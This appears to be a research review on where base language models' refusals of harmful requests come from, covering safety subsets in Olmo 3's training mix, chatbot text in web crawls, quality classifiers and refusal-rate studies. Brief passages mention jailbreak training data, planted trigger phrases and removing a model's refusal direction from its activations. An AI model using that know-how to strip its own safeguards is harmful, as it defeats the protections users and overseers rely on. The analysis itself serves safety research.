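The models trained with special tokens could still do arithmetic, but they kept printing the tokens in their answers, which prevented the scoring program from finding the result. The version with an ordinary-text template did almost as well as the version without one, so Ettinger and colleagues attribute the failures to the new tokens, which were absent from the model's pretraining data. Ai2 dropped both the tokens and the template. It joined the messages of each conversation with two newlines, so requests and responses appear as plain text separated by blank lines.

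A base model that prints chat tokens unprompted has probably trained on chat data, and some researchers use this as a test for contamination. The test would miss Olmo 3, which trained on over a million documents of chat and instruction data.

The format also affects how researchers should test the model. The obvious way to prompt a base model without chat markup is to type a request, leave a blank line, and let the model continue. This prompt is neutral for most base models, but for Olmo 3 it exactly matches the format of the Tülu 3 examples, so the mid-training data can still influence the response even without the chat template.

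Small changes in format can greatly affect how a model performs. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, edited the training data of SmolLM3, a small open model, so that "Okay" at the start of a paragraph usually introduced a quiz question. The resulting model solved 2.4% of a set of mathematics problems when its response started with "Okay" after a blank line, and 25.0% when "Okay" came after the tag that opens SmolLM3's reasoning traces. The developers of Marin, another open family, found all of GSM8K in their training data but no gain on the test, which they attribute to the leaked copy being formatted differently from the test. A model could likewise have learned to refuse in one format but rarely do so in another.

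### Did the safety examples stay in?

The Tülu 3 data is where curated refusals are most likely to be. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, put the collection together to turn base models into assistants. The released version has 939,000 examples, according to Allen Institute for AI's *tulu 3 datasets*, a page that lists the project's data. About 110,000 of them come from three safety datasets, which are also the safety component of the Tülu 3 mixture in *Puro-2B* (2026):

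- CoCoNot supplies about 11,000 examples. It teaches a model when not to comply, and unsafe requests are only one of its categories. Others include questions with a false premise and tasks that a language model cannot perform.
- WildGuardMix supplies about 50,000. Its developers built it to train a moderation model. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. They cover harmless and harmful requests, stated directly or in disguise, and the responses include both refusals and compliance.
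- WildJailbreak supplies another 50,000 or so. It pairs harmful requests, some of them disguised, with harmless requests that resemble them, so that a model learns to refuse the first kind and answer the second.

Ai2 used an expanded version of this collection in Olmo 3. According to Ettinger and colleagues, it includes examples that the Tülu 3 team had created and then filtered out of the final version. The expanded pool has 1.95 million documents, about twice the number released, and 1.45 million of them went into the mix. Ettinger and colleagues also mention new formatting, but don't say whether the safety subsets stayed.

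The evidence suggests that they did. Removing 110,000 examples by category would be a third change, and it would probably be listed with the other two. Wang and colleagues also collected "refusal-shaped" text from Olmo 3's training data to compare with the model's internal states, and found some in both the pretraining and mid-training data. This shows that the mid-training mix contains text that looks like refusals, but not that the text came from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix or WildJailbreak. It could have come from ordinary web pages, which make up over a quarter of the mix.

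Ai2 could also have removed the examples unintentionally. Before mid-training, Ai2 deleted documents that overlapped with any benchmark in its evaluation suite, including the benchmarks' training splits. If the suite included a safety benchmark built from one of these datasets, this step could have removed matching examples.

The published descriptions therefore don't settle whether the Olmo 3 mid-training mix contains safety data, but the mix itself can be checked. It is included in Allen Institute for AI's *olmo 3 pre training*, the page that collects the released datasets. Someone could take a few thousand prompts from the three safety datasets and search the mix for their 13-token runs, as Shi and colleagues did for OLMo 2. The new formatting would not interfere with the search, since it changes only what comes between messages. Until someone does this, it is sensible to assume that the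 finished Olmo 3 base models were trained on safety data.

### How much safety data the model may have seen

Suppose the safety subsets did stay. The number of safety tokens is then the size of the mix, times the share of the mix that comes from Tülu 3, times the share of Tülu 3 that is safety data:

$$100\text{ billion} \times 0.011 \times \frac{110{,}000}{939{,}000} \approx 0.13\text{ billion}.$$

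The last factor is the weakest part of this estimate, because it comes from the released Tülu 3 collection and Ai2 used the larger pool. The extra million or so examples might contain no safety data, or more than the released ones do. The table shows how much this could change the estimate. The last column adds the long-context stage, which comes after mid-training and is discussed below.

| Assumption about the extra examples | Safety share of the pool | Safety documents in mid-training | Safety tokens in mid-training | With long-context stage (7B model) |
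|---|---|---|---|---|
| None are safety data | 5.6% | 82,000 | 0.06 billion | 0.08 billion |
| Same share as in the released set | 11.7% | 170,000 | 0.13 billion | 0.17 billion |
| Twice that share | 17.8% | 258,000 | 0.20 billion | 0.26 billion |

The token counts also depend on the assumption that safety examples are as long as the others. The average Tülu 3 document in the mix has about 760 tokens, but a plain refusal may have a few dozen. The real number of safety tokens could therefore be several times lower for the same number of documents.

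These figures are upper bounds on the number of refusals for a given safety share, since many safety examples contain a helpful answer. If half of the safety examples were refusals, the middle row would give about 85,000 refusals.

The 0.13 billion safety tokens are about one in 800 tokens of the mix, and for each one there are over 200 tokens of other questions, instructions and reasoning. The share is small, but the released Tülu 3 collection contains only about 110,000 safety examples. On the middle assumption, an Olmo 3 base model has trained on more safety examples before fine-tuning than a chat model does in one full pass through Tülu 3. The main difference is that the base model's examples were scattered among web pages and code.

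Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence that a small share of a late mix can change a model's behaviour. Reasoning traces make up 0.55% of the tokens in the final stage of SmolLM3's pretraining, and most of them begin with "Okay". The researchers changed that word to "Chicken" in about 1,500 places and trained the model on 2 billion tokens of the edited mix. When responses started with "Chicken", the share of mathematics problems answered correctly rose from 1.1% before the edit to 11.7% after it.

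The new cue relied at least partly on a skill the model already had. In Olmo 3, starting a response with "Okay" improved mathematics scores even before mid-training, though the advantage grew during it. The 1,500 edits could attach existing behaviour to a new trigger. If refusal works the same way, about 100,000 safety examples could lead a model to apply a habit of declining, picked up from web pages, to harmful requests followed by a blank line.

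### Mid-training data in the long-context stage

In Olmo 3's third training stage, Ai2 extended the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 to about 65,000 tokens. A sample of the mid-training mix makes up 66.1% of the data for this stage, because an early run with mostly long documents had lowered scores on ordinary tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that sample is 33.0 billion of the 50 billion tokens.

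That is 33% of the mid-training mix by tokens and 34% by documents, which suggests that Ai2 sampled it evenly. If so, the model was trained on another 1.7 billion tokens of FLAN and another 0.4 billion tokens of Tülu 3 data. The 32-billion-parameter model's long-context stage was twice as long and included twice as much of each. On the middle assumption, that stage would include about 0.09 billion tokens of safety data.

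The "base model" that most people download is the product of all three stages, so it has been trained on the instruction data twice. Comparing the stage-1 and stage-2 checkpoints is a better way to measure the effect of mid-training than comparing stage 1 with the finished model, which also reflects the second round of training on the same data and a change in document length.

Developers outside Ai2 have also used the mix. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training the model on three variants of Dolma 3 Dolmino and averaging the results. The variants differ only in some science and reasoning subsets, so all three contain the Tülu 3 data. If the Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE base models both refuse harmful requests, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tülu 3 data could be the cause in both.

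### Other open families

Pythia is the cleanest family by design. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained it on the Pile, a public corpus it assembled in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues note that Pythia's release is limited to pretraining. With no mid-training, every checkpoint counts as a stage-1 checkpoint. But Pythia is old and small. Its largest model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used to train Olmo 3 in stage 1. If Pythia refused harmful requests selectively, that would be strong evidence for the strong claim, but if it didn't, the reason might be that it rarely recognizes a request as a request.

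Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, is similar but trained on more data, about 1.3 trillion tokens of public web text and code, with no separate curated stage. LLM360 released 360 checkpoints. The web crawls run into early 2023, so they could include a few months of ChatGPT output. LLM360 used safety examples only afterwards, to fine-tune a separate model called AmberSafe.

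Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has three pretraining stages and adds synthetic reasoning traces only in the last. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the last stage's mix from public sources at the published proportions and trained on it from the released second-stage checkpoint. Their work shows that outsiders can repeat the final stage with one ingredient changed, as a test of the middle claim requires. The second-stage checkpoint is the one to test, but a researcher would first have to search the data from the first two stages for instruction examples, since those stages could contain kinds other than reasoning traces.

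A checkpoint's position in a list can mislead, as it does with Marin, which is led by researchers at Stanford. Ettinger and colleagues compare three checkpoints of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. The first, Phoenix, scores 11.2 on mathematics, and the second, Starling, scores 40.5 after a cooldown on better data. Phoenix is not a stage-1 checkpoint, even though it comes first, because Marin's developers had already cooled the model down on a curated mix that drew on OLMo 2's Dolmino data, and then raised the learning rate again. A test of the middle claim needs a checkpoint from before that first cooldown.

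Apertus, a Swiss family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, has a two-phase cooldown. Ettinger and colleagues report scores at 12 trillion tokens, before the cooldown, and at 13.5 and 15 trillion. The smaller model's mathematics score rises from 19.2 to 29.3 over this period, while mid-training raised Olmo 3 7B's from 23.5 to 59.8. The smaller rise suggests that Apertus's late data was less concentrated on benchmark-like tasks. Determining whether that data included instructions or refusals would require a search of the released data. The checkpoint at 12 trillion tokens is the natural candidate for a base model trained without this late data.

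Gaperon is a family of French and English language models from Inria, a French research institute. Its developers released hundreds of checkpoints and changed the data mix several times during training. Later mixes contain instruction-style examples, and one version deliberately includes benchmark test sets to measure how much this contamination raises scores. The developers also planted harmless trigger phrases in the data for safety research, so "safety" in a description of Gaperon's data may refer to these phrases, which are unrelated to refusal. Only checkpoints from the early mixes are useful for the middle claim.

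EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained the Deep Ignorance models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, with and without text related to biological weapons. The filter removes text by subject, including refusals on that subject, so the unfiltered control is more useful for studying where refusal comes from. The control's main pretraining data comes from DCLM and has the same pre-2023 cutoff as OLMo 2's, and the developers released a checkpoint from before the final annealing stage. The control was trained on only about 500 billion tokens, so it has some of Pythia's limitations.

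### What each family can support

Model families with open data differ mainly in whether they have a checkpoint from before training on curated data and whether their web text predates ChatGPT. Olmo 3 has such a checkpoint, but its web text does not predate ChatGPT. Pythia meets both conditions but is a weak language model. Among the families here, OLMo 2 has the best combination of capable models, searchable data and an early web cutoff.

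The last column of the table below gives the strongest version of the claim that each model family could support if the right checkpoint refused. An entry there is not evidence that the checkpoint does refuse. A rating of "Strong" also depends on a search of the corpus for machine-written refusals, because an early cutoff date makes them rare but does not rule them out.

| Family | Data inspectable | Stage-1 checkpoint released | Instruction data | Safety data | Web cutoff | Strongest claim it can support |
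|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Yes | Yes, all of them | None added | None added | 2020 | Strong, but the models are small |
| OLMo 2 | Yes | Yes | FLAN, 11–17% of mid-training | No safety dataset listed | End of 2022 for most web text | Strong, at stage 1 |
| Deep Ignorance, unfiltered | Yes | Yes | Annealing mix needs a search | None known | End of 2022 for main pretraining | Strong, before annealing |
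| Amber | Yes | Yes | None declared | Only in AmberSafe | Early 2023 | Middle, close to strong |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | FLAN, Tülu 3 and reasoning traces from stage 2 on | Probable from stage 2 on, unconfirmed | December 2024 at stage 1 | Middle, at stage 1 |
| SmolLM3 | Yes | Yes, before the final stage | Reasoning traces in the final stage, earlier stages need a search | None known | 2024 or later | Middle, before the final stage |
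| Marin 8B | Yes | Yes, but Phoenix is not one | In cooldown mixes | None known | 2024 | Middle, before the first cooldown |
| Apertus | Yes | Yes, at 12 trillion tokens | Needs a search | Needs a search | 2024 | Middle, if the search finds nothing |
| Gaperon | Yes | Yes | In later mixes | None known | After 2022 | Middle, from an early mix |
| K2-Horizon | Described in detail | None free of fine-tuning data | Yes, in pretraining | Yes, in pretraining | Not stated | Weak |
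| Nemotron | Partly | None known | Yes | Released part can be searched | Not stated | Weak |
| MiniCPM | Some named public datasets | Unclear | Yes, in the decay phase | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Weak |
| Qwen | No | None known | Yes, in pretraining | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Weak |
| Gemma | No | None known | Not disclosed | Filtering only | January 2025 for Gemma 4 | Weak |
| Llama 3 | No | None known | Not listed | Not disclosed | 2023 | Weak |
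| DeepSeek-V3 | No | None known | Not listed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Weak |
| GLM-5, Kimi-Dev | No | None known | Agent data in mid-training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Weak |
| Yi-Lightning, EngGPT2 | No | None known | Yes for Yi-Lightning, possible for EngGPT2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Weak at most |

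## Refusals in ordinary web text and in the filters that select it

Web crawls since November 2022 include ChatGPT answers that people posted online, including refusals, and some widely used filters for selecting crawled pages favour those that resemble a chatbot's answers. A model may therefore learn some of its refusals from chatbot text even if its developer keeps every instruction and safety dataset out of general pretraining.

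### Chatbot text in web crawls

Refusals can get onto the web when a user pastes a conversation into a forum, a blogger quotes a refusal to complain about it, or a seller publishes a product description without noticing that it begins with a refusal.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much machine-written text Common Crawl contains, using a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last crawl, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%.

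Software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes, and the researchers corrected for them. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share $e$ of human pages and correctly flags a share $s$ of machine-written ones. If the true share of machine-written pages is $p$, the detector will flag a share $f = sp + e(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}.$$

The team measured the false-positive rate $e$ on crawls from before 2022, counting every flagged page as an error. For the main detector, $e$ was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. On test sets of known authorship, the detection rate $s$ was about 72.5% for fully machine-written English. At these rates, if the detector flagged 10% of English-only pages, the estimated machine-written share would be about 8%. In the full model, the error rates also vary with page length and type of website. As a check, the team ran a commercial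 detector on 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages, and it flagged two.

The growth rates Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 16% of English-only pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in January 2025, just after Olmo 3's web data ends. The share in Olmo 3's corpus is probably much lower, because Ettinger and colleagues combined 104 crawls, most of them from before ChatGPT. However, when several pages were nearly identical, they kept the most recently crawled copy, which pushes the share up because a version lightly edited with a chatbot could replace the original.

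Refusals are probably a tiny part of the machine-written text on the web. Someone who asks a chatbot for a product description usually publishes the description, but has nothing to publish if the chatbot refuses. Most machine-written pages would therefore teach a model what a helpful answer looks like.

### Searching for refusal phrases

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a report on a large web dataset, comes closest to counting refusals. It measures how often seven phrases typical of ChatGPT appear in each crawl. Their frequency was roughly constant until the spring 2023 crawl and then rose steeply. Only one of the phrases, "as a large language model", is typical of refusals. The others include "delve", "rich tapestry" and "certainly!", which usually opens a helpful answer. Hugging Face cautions that people use these phrases too, and that many ChatGPT answers contain none of them. The trend is good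 evidence that ChatGPT's output entered the crawls, but it doesn't show how many refusals came with it.

Nobody appears to have published a count of refusal phrases in Common Crawl, the Pile or Dolma, the corpus behind Ai2's models. Tools such as Infini-gram, which finds exact occurrences of a phrase in a very large corpus, could produce one. *Gaperon* (2025) used Infini-gram to look for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and found 24% of them in OLMo 2's training data and 1% in its predecessor's. The search missed copies with different formatting and counted generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

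A search for "I can't help with that" would make both kinds of error. It would also return a plumber's reply declining to work on an unfamiliar boiler alongside a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb. A useful count would have to record the text before each match, and someone would have to read a sample to identify who was declining what.

### People also write that they can't help

A simpler explanation for refusals in base models is that the models learned them from ordinary forum replies, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how." The web may contain a great many of these. A model that learned to refuse from them should produce short claims of inability, without explaining that the request is unethical, offering a safer alternative or mentioning being an AI.

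This explanation can account for a model that refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Most people can suggest a soup recipe, but very few know how to make a nerve agent. A model that had learned when people admit ignorance would decline the nerve agent request more often, whether or not it represented the request as harmful. Researchers could test this with harmless requests that few people can answer, such as how to retune a church organ. If the model declined those about as often as the harmful ones, inability would explain the refusals better than harmfulness would.

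People also refuse on principle. Forum moderators, pharmacists and lawyers all write that they won't help with something, and explain why. Novelists and screenwriters have written refusals for machines too. The best known is HAL 9000's "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that" in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. So if a base model gives a moral reason for refusing, that suggests chatbot text leaked into its training data, but doesn't prove it.

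| Possible source | Typical wording | What it declines |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't know the answer | "Sorry, no idea how to do that" | Anything difficult, harmful or not |
| People who object to the request | "That's illegal", "We don't allow that here" | Mostly requests that break a law, rule or norm |
| Chatbot answers posted online | An apology with a reason, often an alternative, sometimes "As an AI" | Harmful requests, and tasks the chatbot cannot perform |

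*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) offers some indirect evidence about whether base models pick up the style of chatbots. It describes two collections of text that language models wrote as continuations of human texts. In the English collection, "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words, compared with 7 in the human originals. Most of these occurrences come from instruction-tuned models, and the phrase is rare or absent in text from base models. The paper suggests that such stock phrases spread when developers tune one model on another's output.

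If leaked text had strongly shaped these base models, they might have used the phrase more. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gave each model the first 500 words of a human text, and a base model would likely continue in the same style. A prompt written as a question to an assistant might bring out chatbot wording that a page from a novel would not.

### How a quality classifier selects pages

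Developers crawl far more text than they use, and many select from it with a quality classifier. The method in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM data in OLMo 2, has four steps:

1. Collect examples of the kind of text that the model should see more of. These are the positive examples.
2. Take random web pages as negative examples.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to tell the two sets apart.
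4. Score every page in the crawl and keep those above a chosen percentile.

The classifier, fastText, assigns a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ to each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a page $d$. It averages the $n$ vectors and turns the result into a probability that the page belongs with the positive examples:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid d) = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v}_i\right).$$

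Here $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each word or pair raises or lowers the score depending on how much more common it was in one set than in the other. "Quality" therefore means resemblance to the positive examples the developers chose.

DCLM's developers chose text in instruction and question-and-answer formats as the positive examples for their classifier. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) identifies the two sources as OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset for training assistants, and highly rated answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that this type of classifier misjudged, and suggests that it undervalues well-written news articles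 because they are common among the negative examples and scarce among the positive ones. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset from other developers that combines DCLM's classifier with a second classifier trained partly on synthetic text.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a new version and added two chat datasets to the positive examples: UltraChat-200k (synthetic dialogues) and WildChat-1M (real conversations between users and ChatGPT). They used the scores to sort the pages within each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In one example, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times.

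The filter can change the mix a great deal. Ai2 drew 4.51 trillion tokens of web text from a pool of 8.14 trillion, so the average token in the pool appeared about 0.55 times in the mix. A page that appeared seven times had about 13 times the weight it would have had without the filter. Ai2 kept chat data out of stage 1, as its policy required, but chat data still influenced which web pages were included.

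Whether this favours refusals depends on the positive examples. Real conversations with ChatGPT probably include some refusals. If so, word pairs such as "I cannot" may be more common in the positive examples than on random web pages, and would raise the scores of old forum replies as well as leaked transcripts that contain them. But if the people who compiled the datasets removed most refusals first, these word pairs might lower the score.

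### The nearest measurement

No published study seems to have measured how these classifiers rank refusals. In the closest experiment, *Gaperon* mixed 35 benchmark questions with their answers into 99,965 web pages and had four classifiers rank all 100,000 documents. The DCLM classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, the school mathematics set, in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make such text about 20 times as common in the remaining data.

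Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour the benchmark questions. Its developers had trained it on ratings of general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, so the result supports the idea that the choice of training examples matters. The DCLM finding is less useful as a guide to refusals because it rests on only 25 questions, and a refusal is shorter than a worked solution and contains no answer. Researchers could repeat the experiment at very little cost with a few hundred refusals, half from people and half from chatbots.

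Another common type of classifier is trained on a chatbot's ratings. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with safety training, rate about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small model to predict the ratings and discarded every page that scored below 3, which removed 92% of the dataset. A bare refusal teaches the reader nothing, so this filter might remove it. However, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rephrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia raises its score on an educational classifier. A refusal within a long, polished explanation could therefore score well.

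### What a cutoff before November 2022 controls for

A page that Common Crawl saved before ChatGPT's release cannot contain ChatGPT's answers, which makes early models useful for studying the origin of refusal. *Task Contamination* (2023) puts the latest training data at October 2021 for Meta's OPT and August 2022 for BLOOM and the first LLaMA. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) dates the Common Crawl portion of LLaMA's data to between 2017 and 2020.

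An early cutoff keeps human refusals in the data, as a test of the strong claim requires. It doesn't exclude text from earlier language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, although Visokay and colleagues treat the amount on the web before 2022 as negligible. Later chatbots can also still influence how the older text is filtered, as with the DCLM classifier that selected OLMo 2's web pages. If OLMo 2's stage-1 checkpoint refused, that would be good evidence that a model can learn refusal from human writing, but weaker evidence that it would learn refusal from an ordinary sample of that writing.

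Cleaning a later corpus is a poor substitute for using an early one. If 16% of the later corpus's pages are machine-written and a developer removes every page the main detector flags, the share falls only to about 5% at the English error rates above. Detectors are also least reliable on short passages, and one that scores whole pages could easily miss a two-sentence refusal quoted in a long human discussion.

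Age and capability are harder to control for. The first LLaMA and Pythia both refuse some harmful requests, but they are weaker than recent models and often respond incoherently. If a newer model refuses more often or more fluently, the cause could be leaked chatbot text, but it could also be more training, better filtering or added instruction data.

Training identical models on crawls from different years would remove some, but not all, of these differences. Hugging Face trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each crawl, 192 in total, using 27 billion tokens per model. Models trained on the last few crawls scored well on benchmarks, and the team could not establish why. Repeating this with a test of refusal would compare models that differed in capability as well as in how much chatbot text they were trained on. A better experiment would train one model on a single recent crawl and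 another on a copy of it with the chatbot transcripts replaced by human text on the same subjects.

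## Tests of refusal in released base models

Even if a training corpus contains refusals, a model may not have learned to produce them. Researchers can check by giving base models harmful requests and reading the responses. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did this in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) and found that base models declined about half of the requests. Readers objected that some of these models had not been trained on plain web text.

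### The experiment in "Base LLMs refuse too"

The team tested the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B alongside their chat versions, which for LLaMA was Vicuna 7B. Each model received the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The team used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has one fixed response. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase, and also read responses as a check.

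On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of a set of harmless requests. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, so Qwen and Gemma must have averaged slightly under half. With 100 requests, sampling error could move any one model's rate by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between the three could be due to chance.

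The 3% figure is an average over three base models, so none of them can have refused more than about 10% of the harmless requests. All three were therefore somewhat selective, at least when the harmless requests were easy. The team took these requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, most of which a model can attempt without special knowledge.

A base model continues text, so the researchers needed prompts that a refusal could plausibly continue, and they used a different one for each model. Qwen worked with its own chat template. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense under its official template, so they changed the label "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used the labels from Vicuna's prompt, with USER before the request and ASSISTANT after it, but left out its opening description of a helpful and polite AI assistant to avoid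 giving the base model too much guidance. All three prompts still indicated that an "assistant" was about to reply.

Many of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals resembled those of a chat model. LLaMA 1's were short and blunt, and it sometimes just repeated the instruction. Vicuna's were long and moralising, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1's refusals may differ because it is a weaker model, rather than because its training data lacked ChatGPT's answers.

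The team also found that adding a refusal direction to the activations of Qwen and Gemma raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, and that removing it nearly eliminated these refusals. Adding a direction in LLaMA 1 also induced refusals, many of them "incompetent refusals" in which the model responded that it didn't understand or couldn't help. But removing the direction barely changed LLaMA 1's refusal rate.

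### The objection about training data

One reader suspected that the three models had received some safety fine-tuning before release and so were not pure base models. This reader suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. Another reader, Lawrence Chan, pointed out that, according to the developers' reports, Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data and model-written text, and Gemma 2's pretraining data was filtered for safety.

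The commenter who made this objection most fully in the replies argued that Qwen2's base models refuse because of their developers' choices about data. The commenter said these models reliably follow both the Qwen 1.5 chat template and simple user and assistant labels, and score about as well on standard benchmarks as the fine-tuned versions, which makes them very different from older base models such as GPT-2 or Pythia. For Gemma, the commenter guessed that filtering out unsafe text mattered more than leaked ChatGPT answers.

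The experiment used Qwen 1.5, but the evidence concerns Qwen2. This leaves only a small gap in the argument, because Qwen's developers had used instruction data in pretraining since their first models.

One respondent defended calling Qwen and Gemma base models, arguing that a model trained with filtering and extra instruction data still learned by predicting the next word on the internet, and that it makes little difference whether some kinds of data come late in training. The objector answered that the dispute was about the words "on the internet", not the training objective, because the instruction examples were private and a model had written some of the text. This seems right, because the middle claim is about the data. The objection applies fully to Qwen but less clearly to Gemma, since filtering alone is compatible with the middle claim.

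The authors accepted the point about both models and added it to their limitations, but argued that LLaMA 1 did look like a pure base model, since its web text predates ChatGPT. They also ran the suggested test on Pythia 12B, using plain user and assistant labels, and the model refused 13% of harmful requests.

These two results partly persuaded the critics. The commenter who had made the fuller argument withdrew it after thinking more about LLaMA 1, but still thought it plausible that newer base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently because of filtered and synthetic data as well as leaked ChatGPT text. The reader who had proposed Pythia replied that the result "changes my mind somewhat". That reader could not find examples of Pythia's refusal in the Pile, its training corpus, and found it hard to imagine a person writing it.

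The remaining objection is narrower and harder to answer. The newer models refuse like chatbots and LLaMA 1 mostly does not, as expected if older web text teaches a model to say it can't help and newer data teaches it to explain why it won't. One author also suspected that base models pick up refusal from people saying online that they don't know something. Phrase matching counts both kinds of response as refusals, so the 48% may combine two behaviours with different origins.

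### Earlier and later figures

Kissane and colleagues added a note crediting earlier work by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Qi, Panda and colleagues had given 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. By this measure, 68.6% of Llama 2's responses and 85.4% of Gemma's were harmful.

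At most 31.4% of Llama 2's responses and 14.6% of Gemma's can therefore have been refusals. The real shares were probably lower, because these figures also include vague answers, wrong answers, repetitions of the request and moderately harmful responses that scored a 4. According to the note, one of the researchers confirmed in correspondence that both base models do refuse.

Qi and colleagues also forced each response to start with a refusal phrase and let the model write the rest. When the phrase was "I apologize", the rate of harmful responses fell to about 14% for both base models. When it was "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma. The researchers attribute this to ordinary pretraining, from which a model learns that text that begins by declining usually goes on declining. A base model can evidently complete a refusal, but how often it starts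 one is an open question.

Newer base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) used 200 harmful requests from the GuidedBench benchmark and measured refusal rates of 97.5% for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (100% for the chat version), 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B (96.0% for chat) and 29.5% for Ministral-3-8B (85.5% for chat). The paper suggests that safety filtering or safety examples in pretraining could be responsible.

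A second measurement of Llama 3.1 gave a much lower refusal rate. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) matched refusal phrases in the responses of a Llama-3.1-8B model it labels "Base". The rate was 17.5% on the 520 AdvBench requests and either 13.8% or 15.0% on HarmBench, depending on the run. If "Base" means the pretrained checkpoint, two teams measured the same weights and got refusal rates that differ by a factor of almost three.

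| Base model | Harmful requests | Base version refuses | Chat version refuses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, averaged | 100 from JailbreakBench | 48% | 90% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, user and assistant labels | Harmful requests | 13% | No chat version tested | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 330 from HEx-PHI | At most 31% | 96% open with a refusal phrase | Qi and colleagues |
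| Gemma-7B | 330 from HEx-PHI | At most 15% | 97% open with a refusal phrase | Qi and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B | 200 from GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 from GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96.0% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, labelled "Base" | 520 from AdvBench | 17.5% | Not compared | *ALIGNBEAM* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 200 from GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |

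The studies used different requests, prompts and scoring, and the two results for Llama 3.1 show how much such choices might matter. Comparisons within a single study are therefore safer than trends across studies, such as refusals rising as developers put more curated data into pretraining. Still, Qwen3.5's 97.5% looks like a result of curated data, given how long Qwen's developers have used instruction data and how few refusals the chat version adds.

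### Behavioural signs of instruction data

When developers don't publish their data, researchers sometimes look for signs of instruction data in a base model's behavior. A model that has only learned to continue documents may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. A model that answers directly has probably been trained on many questions followed by answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. They first gave each question without a template and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the response tried to answer it or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. The Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often without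 a template, and the researchers call it a "nearly pure" base model.

They then scored two Qwen2.5 mathematics models on five benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| A description of a user and an assistant, then the question | 7.9 | 0.0 |

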